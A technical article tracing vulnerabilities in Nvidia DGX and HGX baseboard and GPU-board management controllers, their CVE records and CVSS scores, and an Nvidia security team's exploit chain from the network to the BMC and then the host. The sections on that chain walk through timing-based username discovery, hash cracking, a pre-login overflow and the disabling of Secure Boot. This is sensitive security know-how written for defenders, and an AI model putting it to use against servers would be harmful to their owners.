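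At least some of the faulty code probably came from AMI, although Nvidia describes all of these as flaws in the "NVIDIA BMC". Four of the seven BMC flaws on the DGX-2 are in a component called "SPX", and the full name of AMI's product is MegaRAC SP-X. The DGX-2 and DGX A100 also had the same seven flaws despite having separately numbered BMC firmware, and a common supplier is the simplest explanation. Nvidia or a board supplier could have introduced some of the flaws while adapting the code. But if AMI wrote the code, other server makers may have shipped the same flaws, and their customers would again have had to look under Nvidia's name to learn about them.

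According to Nvidia, the DGX-2 had these seven flaws but none of the four that Eclypsium found. The two machines evidently shared some but not all of AMI's code.

### A buffer overflow in the DGX-1

The oldest DGX, the DGX-1, had a similar problem. On 19 April 2023, Nvidia published a bulletin disclosing six CVEs, including CVE-2023-25505, a buffer overflow in the DGX-1's IPMI code. A buffer overflow can occur when a program copies input into a fixed amount of memory without checking the input's length. Any excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Random excess usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to make the program run their own instructions.

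The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-25505* (2023) gives Nvidia's score as 7.8 and lists BMC versions before 3.39.3 as affected. The attacker must already be on the system with low privileges but needs no help from anyone else. In February 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record, which lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as "total", meaning a successful attacker would gain full control of the affected software.

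CVE-2022-42274, which OSR found in the DGX A100 and DGX-2, has almost the same description as the DGX-1 flaw and the same score, derived from the same eight answers. The DGX-1 flaw could be the same mistake in an older copy of AMI's code, but Nvidia gave it a separate number, which suggests that it's a different mistake.

NVD's *CVE-2023-25505 Detail* (2023) repeats Nvidia's description, which places the flaw in "the AMI MegaRAC BMC". This helps other companies' customers more than the December and March descriptions did. But the CVE Program's record lists only "NVIDIA DGX servers" as affected, so those customers have the same problem as in 2020.

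### CVE-2023-34329 and CVE-2023-34330

In July 2023 Eclypsium disclosed two more flaws from its analysis of the leaked code. Both affected the DGX A100.

The first flaw concerns the internal network link that lets the host send Redfish requests to its own BMC. Under MegaRAC's "No Auth" setting, the BMC accepts requests over this link without a password and recognizes them by their network address. Eclypsium found that an outside attacker could forge certain web request headers to make the BMC treat the request as coming from the host, then create an administrator account. Eclypsium gave this flaw, CVE-2023-34329, a score of 9.1. Attackers later exploited a similar flaw in AMI's Redfish code, CVE-2024-54085.

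CVE-2023-34330, scored 8.2, comes from a development feature that AMI left on by default. The feature accepts code over the internal link and runs it as root. An attacker who controls the host can therefore take complete control of the BMC if they have BMC credentials or the "No Auth" setting is on.

Together the two flaws let an attacker on the management network run any code on the BMC without a password, and Eclypsium gave the combination a severity score of 10. The attack works without a password only when the "No Auth" setting is enabled. Otherwise, the attacker first needs a BMC login of any privilege level.

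In Eclypsium's worst case, an attacker uses one BMC to repeatedly send restart commands to every vulnerable BMC on the same network while locking out the administrators. For a large GPU cluster, the outage would be very expensive. Eclypsium had seen no evidence by then of real attacks using any of the MegaRAC flaws it had found, but it considered the exploit easy to recreate and withheld the details.

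Nvidia's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 23.12.1* confirms that both flaws affected all DGX A100 BMC versions before 00.22.05. The same release improved the security of the BMC's Redfish link to the host. Nvidia doesn't state there whether the A100 shipped with "No Auth" on, so it isn't clear whether a remote attacker could have combined the flaws against a machine with default settings.

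The DGX Station A100 had at least CVE-2023-34329, which Nvidia fixed in BMC version 2.09.00. The DGX-2 probably had neither flaw. Nvidia's *DGX-2 System Firmware Changes* lists only one AMI flaw for BMC version 01.09.00, the release after March 2023, and it is a different one, CVE-2023-37293.

| System | CVE-2022-40259, 40242 and 2827 | CVE-2022-26872 | CVE-2023-34329 and 34330 |
|---|---|---|---|
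| DGX-1 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Not established |
| DGX-2 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Probably unaffected |
| DGX A100 | Fixed in BMC 00.20.04 | Fixed in BMC 00.20.04 | Both fixed in BMC 00.22.05 |
| DGX Station A100 | Fixed in BMC 2.01.00 | Fixed in BMC 2.09.00, though "unaffected" in June 2023 | 34329 fixed in BMC 2.09.00; 34330 not established |

The A100 continued to inherit flaws from AMI. Nvidia's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 24.6.1* lists three more AMI-reported flaws fixed in BMC version 00.23.04, along with further buffer overflows in the IPMI code. AMI also supplies code for the A100's SBIOS. The 23.12.1 update, which fixed the July 2023 pair, also fixed two SBIOS flaws with CVE numbers from 2014, about six years before Nvidia released the A100.

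## August 2023 to January 2024: the DGX H100 flaws and Nvidia's attack on its own servers

Nvidia's first bulletin on the BMC of the DGX H100, the successor to the A100, is dated 28 August 2023 and lists fifteen flaws. Nvidia credits fourteen of them to OSR, the in-house team that had found fifteen BMC flaws in the A100 generation the year before. The bulletin rates each flaw separately, but two of the team's members, Alex Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki, had described at the DEF CON security conference on 12 August how they combined flaws to break into a BMC running AMI's firmware and then into the server it controlled.

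### Fifteen flaws in the DGX H100

BMC version 23.08.18 fixes all fifteen flaws. In the table, the access requirements and the first score come from Nvidia's bulletin, and the NVD scores come mostly from INCIBE's copies of NVD's records. "Same network" is the CVSS category "adjacent network", which for a properly isolated BMC means the management network. "Inside the system" means the attacker can already run code on the machine.

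| CVE | Component | Access needed, according to Nvidia | Nvidia's score | NVD's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-25528 | Web server plugin | Same network, no login | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-25533 | Web interface | Same network, high-privilege login | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-31009 | REST service | Same network, no login | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-25529 | KVM daemon | Same network, no login, special conditions | 8.0 | 8.1 |
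| CVE-2023-25530 | KVM service | Same network, basic login | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-25527 | KVM daemon | Inside the system, basic login | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2023-25531 | IPMI | Same network, basic login, special conditions, an action by someone else | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-31008 | IPMI | Inside the system, basic login | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2023-31010 | IPMI | Same network, high-privilege login | 6.8 | 8.8 |
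| CVE-2023-31015 | REST service | Inside the system, basic login | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2023-25532 | IPMI | Same network, no login | 6.5 | – |
| CVE-2023-31012 | REST service | Same network, high-privilege login | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2023-31013 | REST service | Same network, high-privilege login | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2023-25534 | IPMI | Same network, high-privilege login | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2023-31011 | REST service | Same network, high-privilege login | 5.2 | 8.8 |

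The flaws affect nearly every service that an administrator uses. Five are in IPMI and five are in the REST service, which, like Redfish, takes commands from other programs over the web. Three are in the KVM software and two are in the web server and its pages.

Six of them need a high-privilege login. Someone with that login can already restart the host and replace firmware, but only through the menus and commands that the BMC offers, and the owner can cancel their access by changing the password. Some of these flaws, such as CVE-2023-25533, may let the account holder run their own code on the BMC. That code could bypass those menus and commands, alter the logs and keep running after the password changes.

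CVE-2023-31015 is the only one that Nvidia doesn't credit to OSR. It lets a user of the host bypass the REST service's login checks, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31015* (2023) classifies it as an authentication error. A month earlier, Eclypsium had disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2023-34329, in how MegaRAC recognizes requests from its own host, but Nvidia doesn't connect the two. The score of 6.6 for CVE-2023-31015 may understate its importance for companies that rent out whole servers.

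The CVE records appeared on 20 September, more than three weeks after the bulletin, so owners who relied on the public databases learned about the flaws late. Many of the records got their NVD scores two days after that. Nvidia's own index entry for the bulletin also leaves out CVE-2023-25534.

### Why NVD's scores are higher

Nvidia rated none of the fifteen flaws critical, while NVD rated at least six critical. Of the fourteen flaws with both scores in the table, NVD scored thirteen higher than Nvidia. The two scores match only for CVE-2023-25527, which INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25527* (2023) also lists at 7.8.

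For CVE-2023-25528 there is hardly a disagreement, since Nvidia and NVD differed only on where the attacker can strike from.

The widest gap is for CVE-2023-25534, a flaw in how the IPMI code checks its input. Nvidia gave it 5.7, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25534* (2023) lists 9.8. The answers behind the higher score are in CERT.hr's *CVE-2023-25534* (2023), a record kept by Croatia's national computer emergency team. Replacing Nvidia's answers with NVD's one at a time shows where the 4.1 points come from:

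- Moving the attacker from the same network to any connected network raises the score from 5.7 to 6.0.
- Dropping the need for a login raises it to 8.6.
- Raising the loss of confidentiality and integrity from low to high raises it to 9.8.

So most of the gap comes from whether the attacker needs a login. Nvidia said the attacker needs a high-privilege one, but its one-sentence description of the flaw doesn't mention a login.

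NVD's analysts probably worked from those descriptions. The table has NVD scores for ten flaws besides the session-token leak (CVE-2023-25529) and the three flaws that need access inside the system. NVD gave a 9.8 to the six whose descriptions mention code execution, and an 8.8 to the four whose descriptions mention only milder consequences, such as escalation of privileges. For one of these four, CVE-2023-31010, the security company Intruder's listing shows that NVD based the 8.8 on the attacker needing only a basic login, while Nvidia had based its score on a high-privilege one. Nvidia gave another of the four, CVE-2023-31011, a 5.2, its lowest score in the bulletin, while INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31011* (2023) lists the 8.8. NVD must have used more than the description for at least one flaw, CVE-2023-31008, because it scored the flaw as needing access inside the system, as Nvidia did, and the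 description doesn't mention this.

Nvidia's answers about logins deserve more trust than NVD's, because OSR found these flaws and presumably tested them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in low scores, but a few months later it rated three flaws in the older A100 at 9.0 or higher. Its answer about location is weaker, because it holds only on a well-built network, which some customers don't have. For an owner whose BMCs share a network with ordinary office computers, changing only that answer makes three flaws critical: CVE-2023-25528 at 9.8, CVE-2023-31009 at 9.4 and CVE-2023-25533 at 9.0.

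### A stack overflow, a leaked token and badly protected credentials

CVE-2023-25528 is a stack overflow, a buffer overflow in the part of memory where a program keeps the temporary data of the function it is running. The stack also holds the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends. Excess input can overwrite that address and send the processor to the attacker's instructions.

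The overflow is in a plugin of the BMC's web server. The attacker needs no account because the server has to accept some input before login in order to show the login page. Nvidia didn't name the plugin or say which requests reach the faulty code.

According to Nvidia, CVE-2023-25529 lets an attacker without an account work out another user's session token from small differences in how long the KVM software takes to respond. The token is a long random string that the BMC gives the browser after an administrator logs in. The browser sends it with each later request in place of the password, so anyone who has the token is logged in as that administrator. An attacker can learn from the response time, for example, that the beginning of a guessed token is right, and then work on the rest.

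The attack presumably works only while somebody else has a session open, which would explain why Nvidia and NVD both judged that it depends on special conditions. Nvidia scored the flaw 8.0 and NVD scored it 8.1, but they made different assumptions. Nvidia assumed that the attacker is on the same network and that the damage spreads beyond the BMC, as it would if a stolen KVM session gave the attacker the host's keyboard. According to the ratings CERT.hr lists, NVD assumed that the attacker can be on any network and that the damage is limited to the BMC. NVD also assumed a full loss of availability, while Nvidia assumed none.

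Nvidia published much less about CVE-2023-25531, an "insufficiently protected credentials" flaw in the IPMI code that may let an attacker run code. Nvidia rated it as requiring a basic login, favorable conditions and some action by another person, with damage that spreads beyond the BMC. NVD's rating, as listed by Intruder, includes none of those preconditions, and its score of 9.8 is hard to justify if Nvidia is right about them. A related IPMI flaw in the same category, CVE-2023-25532, requires no login but only discloses information.

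### January 2024: the A100 again

Nvidia published the next bulletin on 11 January 2024. It lists eleven CVEs, and Nvidia labeled it critical, up from high for the August bulletin. The three worst flaws are in the DGX A100's KVM software. iTnews' *Critical bugs patched in Nvidia AI kit* gives Nvidia's scores for these three and for the two flaws that the A100 shares with the H100.

| CVE | Flaw | Nvidia's score | Other score | Affected systems |
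|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-31029 | Stack overflow in the KVM daemon, no login needed | 9.3 | 9.8 | DGX A100 |
| CVE-2023-31030 | Stack overflow in the KVM daemon, no login needed | 9.3 | 9.8 | DGX A100 |
| CVE-2023-31024 | Stack corruption in the KVM daemon, no login needed | 9.0 | 9.8 | DGX A100 |
| CVE-2023-25529 | Session token leaked by timing | 8.0 | 8.1 | DGX A100, DGX H100 |
| CVE-2023-25530 | Poor input checks in the KVM service | 8.0 | 9.8 | DGX A100, DGX H100 |
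| CVE-2023-31033 | A critical function that doesn't check who is calling it | Not established | 8.0 | DGX A100 |
| CVE-2023-31025 | LDAP user injection | Not established | 7.5 | DGX A100 |

The remaining four CVEs are presumably the lower-rated A100 SBIOS flaws that iTnews mentions without listing their numbers. SBIOS version 1.25 fixes those, and BMC version 00.22.05 fixes the BMC flaws.

Nvidia describes the A100's CVE-2023-31029 and the H100's CVE-2023-25528 in almost the same words. In both, an attacker without a login can overflow the stack by sending a specially crafted network packet. Nvidia scored the A100 flaw 9.3 and the H100 flaw 8.8. If the attacker has to be on the same network, the scoring formula only goes above 8.8 when the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Nvidia therefore probably counted damage to the host in the A100's score, as it had for the session-token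 leak, which is also in the KVM daemon. NVD made no such distinction. CERT.hr's *CVE-2023-31029* (2024) and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31024* (2024) both give 9.8, as does the security company Vumetric for CVE-2023-31030. The change in Nvidia's label from high to critical is thus poor evidence that the A100 was less secure than the H100.

GCVE's *CVE-2023-31029* (2024) reproduces CISA's October 2024 assessment of the flaw. CISA knew of no exploitation, but judged that an attacker could automate the attack and would gain total control of the affected software. In a large cluster, one script could attack every BMC on the management network in turn.

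Both of the less severe flaws in the table weaken access control. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31033* (2024) describes a BMC function that should have required authentication but didn't. The other flaw allows injection through LDAP, a protocol that lets a device check logins against a company's central list of accounts. In an injection attack, text entered as a name becomes part of the query and changes its meaning. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31025* (2024), this leaks information.

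Nvidia disclosed and fixed CVE-2023-25529 and CVE-2023-25530 on the H100 in August 2023, but did not publish its bulletin for the A100 until four and a half months later. In the meantime, anyone who suspected that the two machines ran related firmware could have tried the same flaws on an A100. The BMC version that fixed them on the A100 came in update 23.12.1, which also fixed Eclypsium's July pair. Judging by its number, that update came out in December, so owners who installed it promptly had the fixes before the bulletin appeared.

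Vulnerability scanners may still miss the shared flaws on the A100. NVD's *CVE-2023-25529 Detail* (2023) links to both Nvidia bulletins, and its description mentions both the H100 and the A100. INCIBE's entry for the flaw has the same description but lists only H100 versions as affected. For the other shared flaw, even the description in CERT.hr's *CVE-2023-25530* (2023) mentions only the H100.

On 8 February 2024 Nvidia published another bulletin, for the DGX Station A100 and A800 workstations. Fourteen of its eighteen CVEs had already appeared in the December 2022 bulletin, and it includes none of the KVM flaws from January.

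### How OSR took the firmware apart

Nvidia published an account of the OSR study in June 2025, almost two years after the talk. Without source code, the team reverse engineered a firmware image taken from a device, reading its machine code to reconstruct what the program does. It found eighteen flaws and wrote nine working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Nvidia says it used the exploits to measure the flaws' practical effect, check which of its products were vulnerable, and test whether the patches worked.

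Eclypsium had searched AMI's leaked source code for flaws in the same product. OSR's results show that the leak could make attackers' work easier but wasn't necessary, since anyone with a BMC and enough skill could have done what OSR did.

In the DEF CON abstract for *Breaking BMC*, Tereshkin and Zabrocki (2023) promised an attack that would start with no knowledge of a remote BMC except that it ran AMI's firmware with IPMI turned on. The attack would end by writing an implant, a piece of hidden malicious code, to the flash chip that holds the server's firmware. The chain would be "about a dozen bugs long".

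Neither the abstract nor Nvidia's account names the server model that was attacked. If it was the H100, or if the H100 had the same flaws, the talk came before the fix. The version number 23.08.18 looks like a date, 18 August 2023, six days after the talk and ten days before the bulletin.

### From the network to control of the BMC

OSR first looked for a valid username. When someone tried to log in over IPMI, the BMC compared the username given with those on its list, using a standard function that stops at the first character that doesn't match. A name with a correct first letter therefore took very slightly longer to reject than one with a wrong first letter. By measuring the delay, OSR could work out a valid name one character at a time.

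There are about 2.8 trillion possible names of eight lowercase letters and digits, but an attacker who can tell when each character is right needs at most 36 guesses per character, or 288 in total. In practice, they have to repeat each guess many times because ordinary network delays are larger than the timing difference they are trying to measure. The fix is to make the comparison always take the same time.

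OSR needed a username because the BMC gives out IPMI's password hash only for a valid account. Moore traces the discovery of this weakness, which Nvidia identifies as CVE-2013-4786, to Dan Farmer's research in 2013. OSR then used standard word lists to guess the password offline, where the BMC can't count failed attempts or lock the account.

How well that part of the attack works depends on the owner's choices. The attacker can skip the timing measurements if the BMC still has an account called "admin". But the hash is of little use if the password is a random string of sixteen letters and digits, because testing all the possibilities at the speed Lava later measured with eight GPUs would take tens of billions of years.

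Once OSR had one working login, it used an interface on the BMC to query the Redis database of accounts, fetched the usernames and encrypted passwords, and decrypted all the passwords with the keys stored beside them. An intruder who did the same could also try those passwords on other devices where the owner may have reused them.

The other interfaces behind the login gave OSR even more power. One, which Nvidia describes as undocumented, gave anyone with BMC credentials unrestricted access to read and change the memory of the program that handles IPMI. A debugging tool might need such a function, but on a finished product OSR could use it to insert and run its own code.

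OSR also used it to enable a file-download feature in the IPMI program that users couldn't normally see. The team found the feature's hidden setting in memory and switched it on. The feature had a path traversal flaw, which meant that a request could specify a location outside the intended folder. OSR used this flaw to fetch the file where the BMC's operating system keeps its own password hashes. According to Nvidia, these capabilities were on by default and available to anyone who had logged in.

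OSR also found a way in that needs no password, so it works even where strong, unique passwords might have stopped the attacks above. The code that handles logins passed information about each attempt to a logging library, which copied it into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking its length. OSR wrote an exploit that used this flaw to take over the program during a login attempt and run the team's own code, even though the login would have failed.

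### What the missing protections would have changed

Operating systems and compilers have several standard defenses that make errors like this harder to exploit. OSR listed five that the firmware lacked. Nvidia says that because these defenses were missing, the exploit was not difficult to write.

A non-executable stack would have stopped the simplest form of the exploit, because the processor would not have run instructions that the attacker placed on the stack through the input. Attackers usually get around this protection by chaining together fragments of code already in the program, but that takes more work, and they have to know where each fragment is in memory.

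Address space layout randomization (ASLR) hides that information by loading a program at a different address each time it starts. On OSR's target, the IPMI module was always at the same address, so the team could find the position of the hidden download setting in its copy of the firmware and then change the setting on a live machine. ASLR might not have stopped the attack, because the same interface also let OSR read memory and could have been used to search for the setting. But it would have made the attack slower and more likely to crash the service. ASLR also offers less protection on 32-bit chips like the AST2600 than on modern server processors, because there are fewer addresses where the program can be loaded.

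Stack cookies are random values that a program places between a function's data and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the cookie, and the program checks the cookie before the function returns and stops if it is wrong. Cookies might not have stopped this attack because, according to Nvidia, the faulty copy came immediately before a call through a function pointer, the stored address of the function to run next. If OSR overwrote that pointer, the program jumped to OSR's code before it would have checked any cookie. Compilers that add cookies usually also rearrange the stack to keep pointers out of an overflow's path, so the protection could still have helped.

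Control flow integrity addresses this kind of hijack more directly by checking, before each call through a pointer, that the program could legitimately call that destination. Sandboxing would have limited the damage after a successful attack. If the service that handles logins has no permission to read password files or write to flash chips, an attacker who takes it over can't do either without finding another flaw to escape the sandbox.

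These defenses only work against memory errors. They would not have prevented the timing leak, the hash that IPMI sends out, or the storage of passwords beside their keys, because in all three the code ran as written. OSR could still have obtained the full list of accounts from a BMC with all five defenses if one password was weak.

### Two ways from the BMC to the host

Once it controlled the BMC, OSR tried to get into the host, and it succeeded in two ways.

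The simpler way was through KVM, which gives whoever controls the BMC the same access as a technician with a keyboard plugged into the server. When a server starts, a program called the bootloader loads the operating system and passes it parameters, some of which determine what runs first. OSR changed these parameters and got a command line on the host without needing a host username or password or a flaw in the host's software.

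The result depended on the machine's setup. Secure Boot, which makes the host check the signatures of its startup software before running it, was off. Nvidia says that turning it on would not have been enough, because an attacker can use the BMC to open the host's firmware settings and turn it off again, unless those settings have a password. On many Linux systems, Secure Boot also checks only the startup programs and not the parameters, so it might not have blocked this change. A bootloader password would address the change more directly.

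The disk was also unencrypted, so OSR could read everything on it. The team found leftover firmware update images, which helped it study the BMC further. Encryption would have prevented an attacker who booted a different operating system from reading the data, unless the machine unlocked the disk automatically. The same would apply to any model weights stored on the disk.

This method also risks detection. New boot parameters take effect only when the host starts, so the attacker has to restart a running server or wait for someone else to. An unexpected restart during a training run is hard to overlook.

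OSR's other method used the flash chip that holds the host's startup firmware. The team found an interface that let the BMC read and write this chip directly. A BMC can use such access legitimately to repair a server whose firmware is too damaged to start. The chip also stores the host's startup settings, including whether Secure Boot is on. OSR turned Secure Boot off by changing these settings from the BMC. Nvidia emphasizes that the team confirmed on a real machine that this worked.

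The main defense against the KVM method is a password on the firmware settings menu. It would probably not have helped here, because the BMC changed the stored settings by writing to the chip, without opening the menu. The change also remains after the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk.

Nvidia's 2025 account describes only changes to the settings, but the DEF CON abstract describes an implant written to the flash chip. If that worked as described, the attackers' code would run on the host's processors at every start, before the operating system and any security software in it load.

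### Matching the study to CVE numbers

Nvidia names only one CVE in its account, the IPMI weakness from 2013. The descriptions in its bulletins allow some guesses about the others.

| What OSR exploited | Closest CVE | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames leaked by timing | CVE-2022-42288 (DGX A100) | Good: also lets an attacker guess valid names through IPMI |
| Password hash sent before login | CVE-2013-4786 | Certain: Nvidia names it |
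| Passwords stored beside their keys | CVE-2023-25531 (DGX H100) | Weak: the right category, but Nvidia's preconditions don't obviously fit |
| Access to the IPMI program's memory | CVE-2023-31010 or CVE-2023-25534 (DGX H100) | Weak: both are IPMI flaws that need a login |
| Hidden file download | CVE-2022-42287 (DGX A100 and DGX-2) | Fair: download of arbitrary files through IPMI |
| Overflow before login | CVE-2023-25528 (DGX H100) | Good: a stack overflow that needs no account |
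| Writing to the host's flash chip | CVE-2022-42275 (DGX A100) | Partial: the same power, but used by the host through the BMC |

The matches come from both the December 2022 and August 2023 bulletins, which suggests that the study covered firmware common to the A100 and the H100, or that OSR combined results from several machines. The totals don't show which explanation is right, since Nvidia credits OSR with fifteen BMC flaws in the first bulletin and fourteen in the second, while the study reports eighteen.

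Some of the flaws probably have two CVE numbers. OSR reported its findings to AMI, which prepared patches and informed its other customers. Nvidia registered its own CVEs at the same time so that owners of its machines could act before AMI finished its process. Adding up both companies' CVEs would therefore overstate the number of separate flaws.

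## 2025 to 2026: flaws between the BMC and the GPU board's controller

The OSR team went from the BMC to the host, but an intruder can also try to go from the BMC to the GPUs. On 28 February 2025, Nvidia published a bulletin about a flaw on that path, CVE-2024-0114, which affects the HMC on the 8-GPU Hopper board in H100 and H200 servers. The flaw could give a BMC administrator administrator access to the HMC. Nvidia lists code execution, denial of service, privilege escalation, information disclosure and data tampering as possible results.

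The attacker has to control the BMC first, for example through flaws like those OSR exploited or with a stolen password.

### A debug setting on the Hopper board

NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025) lists the type of weakness as "Internal Asset Exposed to Unsafe Debug Access Level or State". Engineers build debug interfaces into chips and boards to inspect them during development and repair. These interfaces often have several levels of access, and a finished product should keep the most powerful ones locked. This type of weakness occurs when the manufacturer assigns the wrong access level to an internal part, which lets unauthorized people reach it.

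The BMC therefore probably had a debugging route into the HMC that was more open than Nvidia intended. Nvidia hasn't said what the route was, but it could have been a serial console or a set of test connections, for example. A firmware update fixed the problem, so it wasn't permanently built into the hardware.

Nvidia found the flaw internally, according to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. The record lists HGX firmware releases 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 as affected, and heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports that release 1.6.0 fixes it. Unlisted releases count as unaffected, including those older than 1.3.0. That is correct if Nvidia introduced the flaw in 1.3.0, but Nvidia may have checked only recent releases, so boards with older firmware aren't necessarily safe.

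The record names only the HGX board, so a DGX owner who searched for the name of their machine would not have found the CVE. But the DGX H100 and H200 almost certainly had the flaw too. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* lists HMC firmware HGX-22.10-1-rc67, the newest affected version. The later DGX update in Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2* contains rc81, which isn't on the list of affected versions.

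Nvidia rated the flaw's severity as high, at 8.1, while Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025) called it low and Rewterz's *NVIDIA Alerts Users to Critical Vulnerabilities Enabling Malicious Code Execution* (2025) called it critical. A low rating makes some sense for a company that is confident in its BMCs, because an attacker must already control a BMC to use the flaw.

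### Why the HMC shouldn't trust the BMC

Nvidia can't control how well HGX server manufacturers write their BMC firmware or how quickly they fix its flaws. If the HMC trusts every BMC administrator completely, the GPU board is only as secure as the BMC it is connected to.

If the boundary works, an attacker who takes over the BMC can only make the requests that the HMC accepts from a BMC. Nvidia can also strengthen the HMC without waiting for server manufacturers to improve their firmware.

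The boundary is also useful in a DGX, because a network attacker normally has to get through the BMC to reach the HMC, and the BMC's network services have had many flaws.

Repairing the HMC is also harder after someone has taken over the BMC, because the update goes through the BMC. An intruder there could block the update and report that it had succeeded. The owner would then need a way to check the HMC's firmware without relying on the BMC's reports.

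### What an HMC administrator can reach

A BMC administrator can update the GPU board's firmware without exploiting a flaw, because GPU tray updates need only a BMC login. Nvidia's update tool can replace the GPUs' startup firmware (VBIOS) and the firmware of the NVSwitches, the tray's FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) and the tray's external roots of trust (ERoTs). Each ERoT is a separate security chip that checks another component's firmware. On a Lenovo GB300 machine, a BMC login is also enough to send new startup firmware for the host without an HMC update.

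The BMC also collects readings from the GPU board. Nvidia's change log for the DGX H100 lists GPU information in the BMC's web menu and energy readings for the processors and GPUs through Redfish. It also lists a bug that occasionally kept the BMC from detecting the HMC after the BMC restarted.

Besides using these functions, an attacker who becomes an HMC administrator may be able to run their own code on the HMC and send the GPUs commands that the BMC cannot request. They could presumably also falsify what the HMC reports, for example by hiding an overheating GPU or showing a firmware version that isn't installed.

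The extent of the HMC's control over power is less clear. The change log shows that administrators can read energy use through the BMC, but not whether the HMC can limit or cut power to a GPU. Nvidia rated the loss of availability as high, so it must have thought that an attacker could at least disable the HMC itself. In its description of the flaw, Nvidia doesn't say whether the GPUs would stop working or whether the attacker could read their memory, which holds a running model's weights.

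Firmware signing limits what the attacker can change permanently. In the DGX GB300 and GB200 release notes, the HMC bundle names end in "prod-signed", meaning Nvidia signed them with the key for finished products. Even an HMC administrator shouldn't be able to make a GPU accept firmware without a valid signature.

The HMC apparently has its own ERoT. Nvidia instructs administrators to check a component called "HGX_ERoT_BMC_0" after updating the GPU tray, and "HGX BMC" is Nvidia's inventory name for the HMC. Administrators wait until the component's status shows that a "background copy" is complete, so the ERoT probably keeps a second copy of the firmware in case the first is damaged.

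Nvidia also supplies signed manifests, called CoRIM files, with some of the GB300 firmware. Each manifest lists the measurements that genuine firmware should produce. If a component signs a report of the firmware it started with, the owner can compare that report with the manifest. A compromised BMC could withhold the report but couldn't forge it without the component's private key. Making this comparison would therefore solve the problem of a BMC that falsely reports an update.

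Signature checks don't stop an attacker from taking over a genuine program while it is running, although a restart may remove code that exists only in memory. The firmware's signature also usually doesn't cover a controller's settings and accounts, because these have to be changeable, and an attacker might use them to regain access. An attacker could also try to install an older firmware version that Nvidia signed but that has known flaws. This would fail if the ERoT rejects old versions, but Nvidia's update instructions don't specify whether it does.

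Signature checks may also be less effective against a debug flaw, because debug access sometimes exists to bypass normal checks. Nvidia doesn't say whether CVE-2024-0114 let an attacker bypass any of the HMC's firmware checks. Rewterz writes that the flaw persists through reboots and lets attackers move across GPU clusters. Neither claim is in Nvidia's description, and signed firmware should make persistence harder.

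### The same weakness in the next generation

On 16 September 2025, Nvidia published a bulletin on CVE-2025-23337, which affects the GB200, GB300 and B300, all from Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper. Its description matches that of CVE-2024-0114 except for the product names, and Nvidia classified both flaws under the same debug weakness.

GCVE (2025) lists one affected version for each product: 1.2 for the GB200, 0.6 for the B300 and "0.8 dev drop" for the GB300. The last two look like development versions, which few customers would have used in production. So the flaw mattered mainly for the GB200, and Nvidia seems to have caught it early in the newer machines.

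The recurrence has at least three possible explanations. Nvidia may have copied the faulty code from Hopper into the Blackwell firmware, and then fixed it on Hopper without fixing the copy. It may have written new code but kept the same design for debug access. Or the Blackwell team may have made a similar mistake independently. The identical weakness and result make one of the first two more likely, but the public descriptions are too short to decide between them. The version names "HGX-22.10-1" and "GB200Nvl-25.08" don't resolve this either, because they could belong to separate code or to branches of the same code.

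All three explanations suggest that Nvidia's process for checking new boards missed a problem the company already knew about. In the six and a half months between the bulletins, anyone with administrator access to a GB200's BMC could have learned from the Hopper bulletin what kind of weakness to look for in the HMC.

Neither record lists the B200, the earlier Blackwell GPU that also comes on an 8-GPU board. The B200 may never have had the flaw, Nvidia may have fixed the flaw before release, or Nvidia may have forgotten to list the B200. The Hopper record covers only the 8-GPU board, so it doesn't show whether the 4-GPU version had the flaw.

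The September record lists only the HMC as affected in HGX systems, but both the HMC and the BMC in DGX systems. Perhaps Nvidia blocked the attack in both controllers on the machines where it supplies both. If so, HGX owners might benefit from a matching BMC change by the server's manufacturer, but Nvidia doesn't mention one. The DGX entry lists two of its three products as "HGX GB300" and "HGC B300", so a scanner searching for "DGX B300" could miss it.

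In both records, CISA lists no known exploitation and judges that an attacker couldn't automate the attack, but rates the technical impact as total. The records also include a score from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In May 2026 the scores were 0.006% for the Hopper flaw and 0.024% for the Blackwell flaw. These are extremely low, but EPSS is based on observed attacks, so it may not be much use for a controller that few security tools monitor.

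### How the score fell from 8.1 to 6.7

Nvidia gave the Hopper flaw a CVSS score of 8.1 (high) and the Blackwell flaw 6.7 (medium), even though it described them in the same words. The scores differ because Nvidia rated two of the eight CVSS base metrics differently. For Hopper, it said that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a changed scope, and that the loss of confidentiality is low. For Blackwell, it said that the scope is unchanged and the loss of confidentiality is high.

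CVSS 3.1 converts each answer into a number and calculates two subscores. Exploitability measures how easy the attack is:

8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × interaction

Both flaws get 0.55 for a local attack, 0.77 for low complexity and 0.85 for requiring no user interaction. The value for requiring high privileges is 0.50 if the scope changes and 0.27 if it doesn't.

The impact subscore starts with the combined loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

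L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

A high loss counts as 0.56 and a low one as 0.22. If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × L. If it changes, the impact is 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15. The base score is the sum of the two subscores, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, and rounded up to one decimal place.

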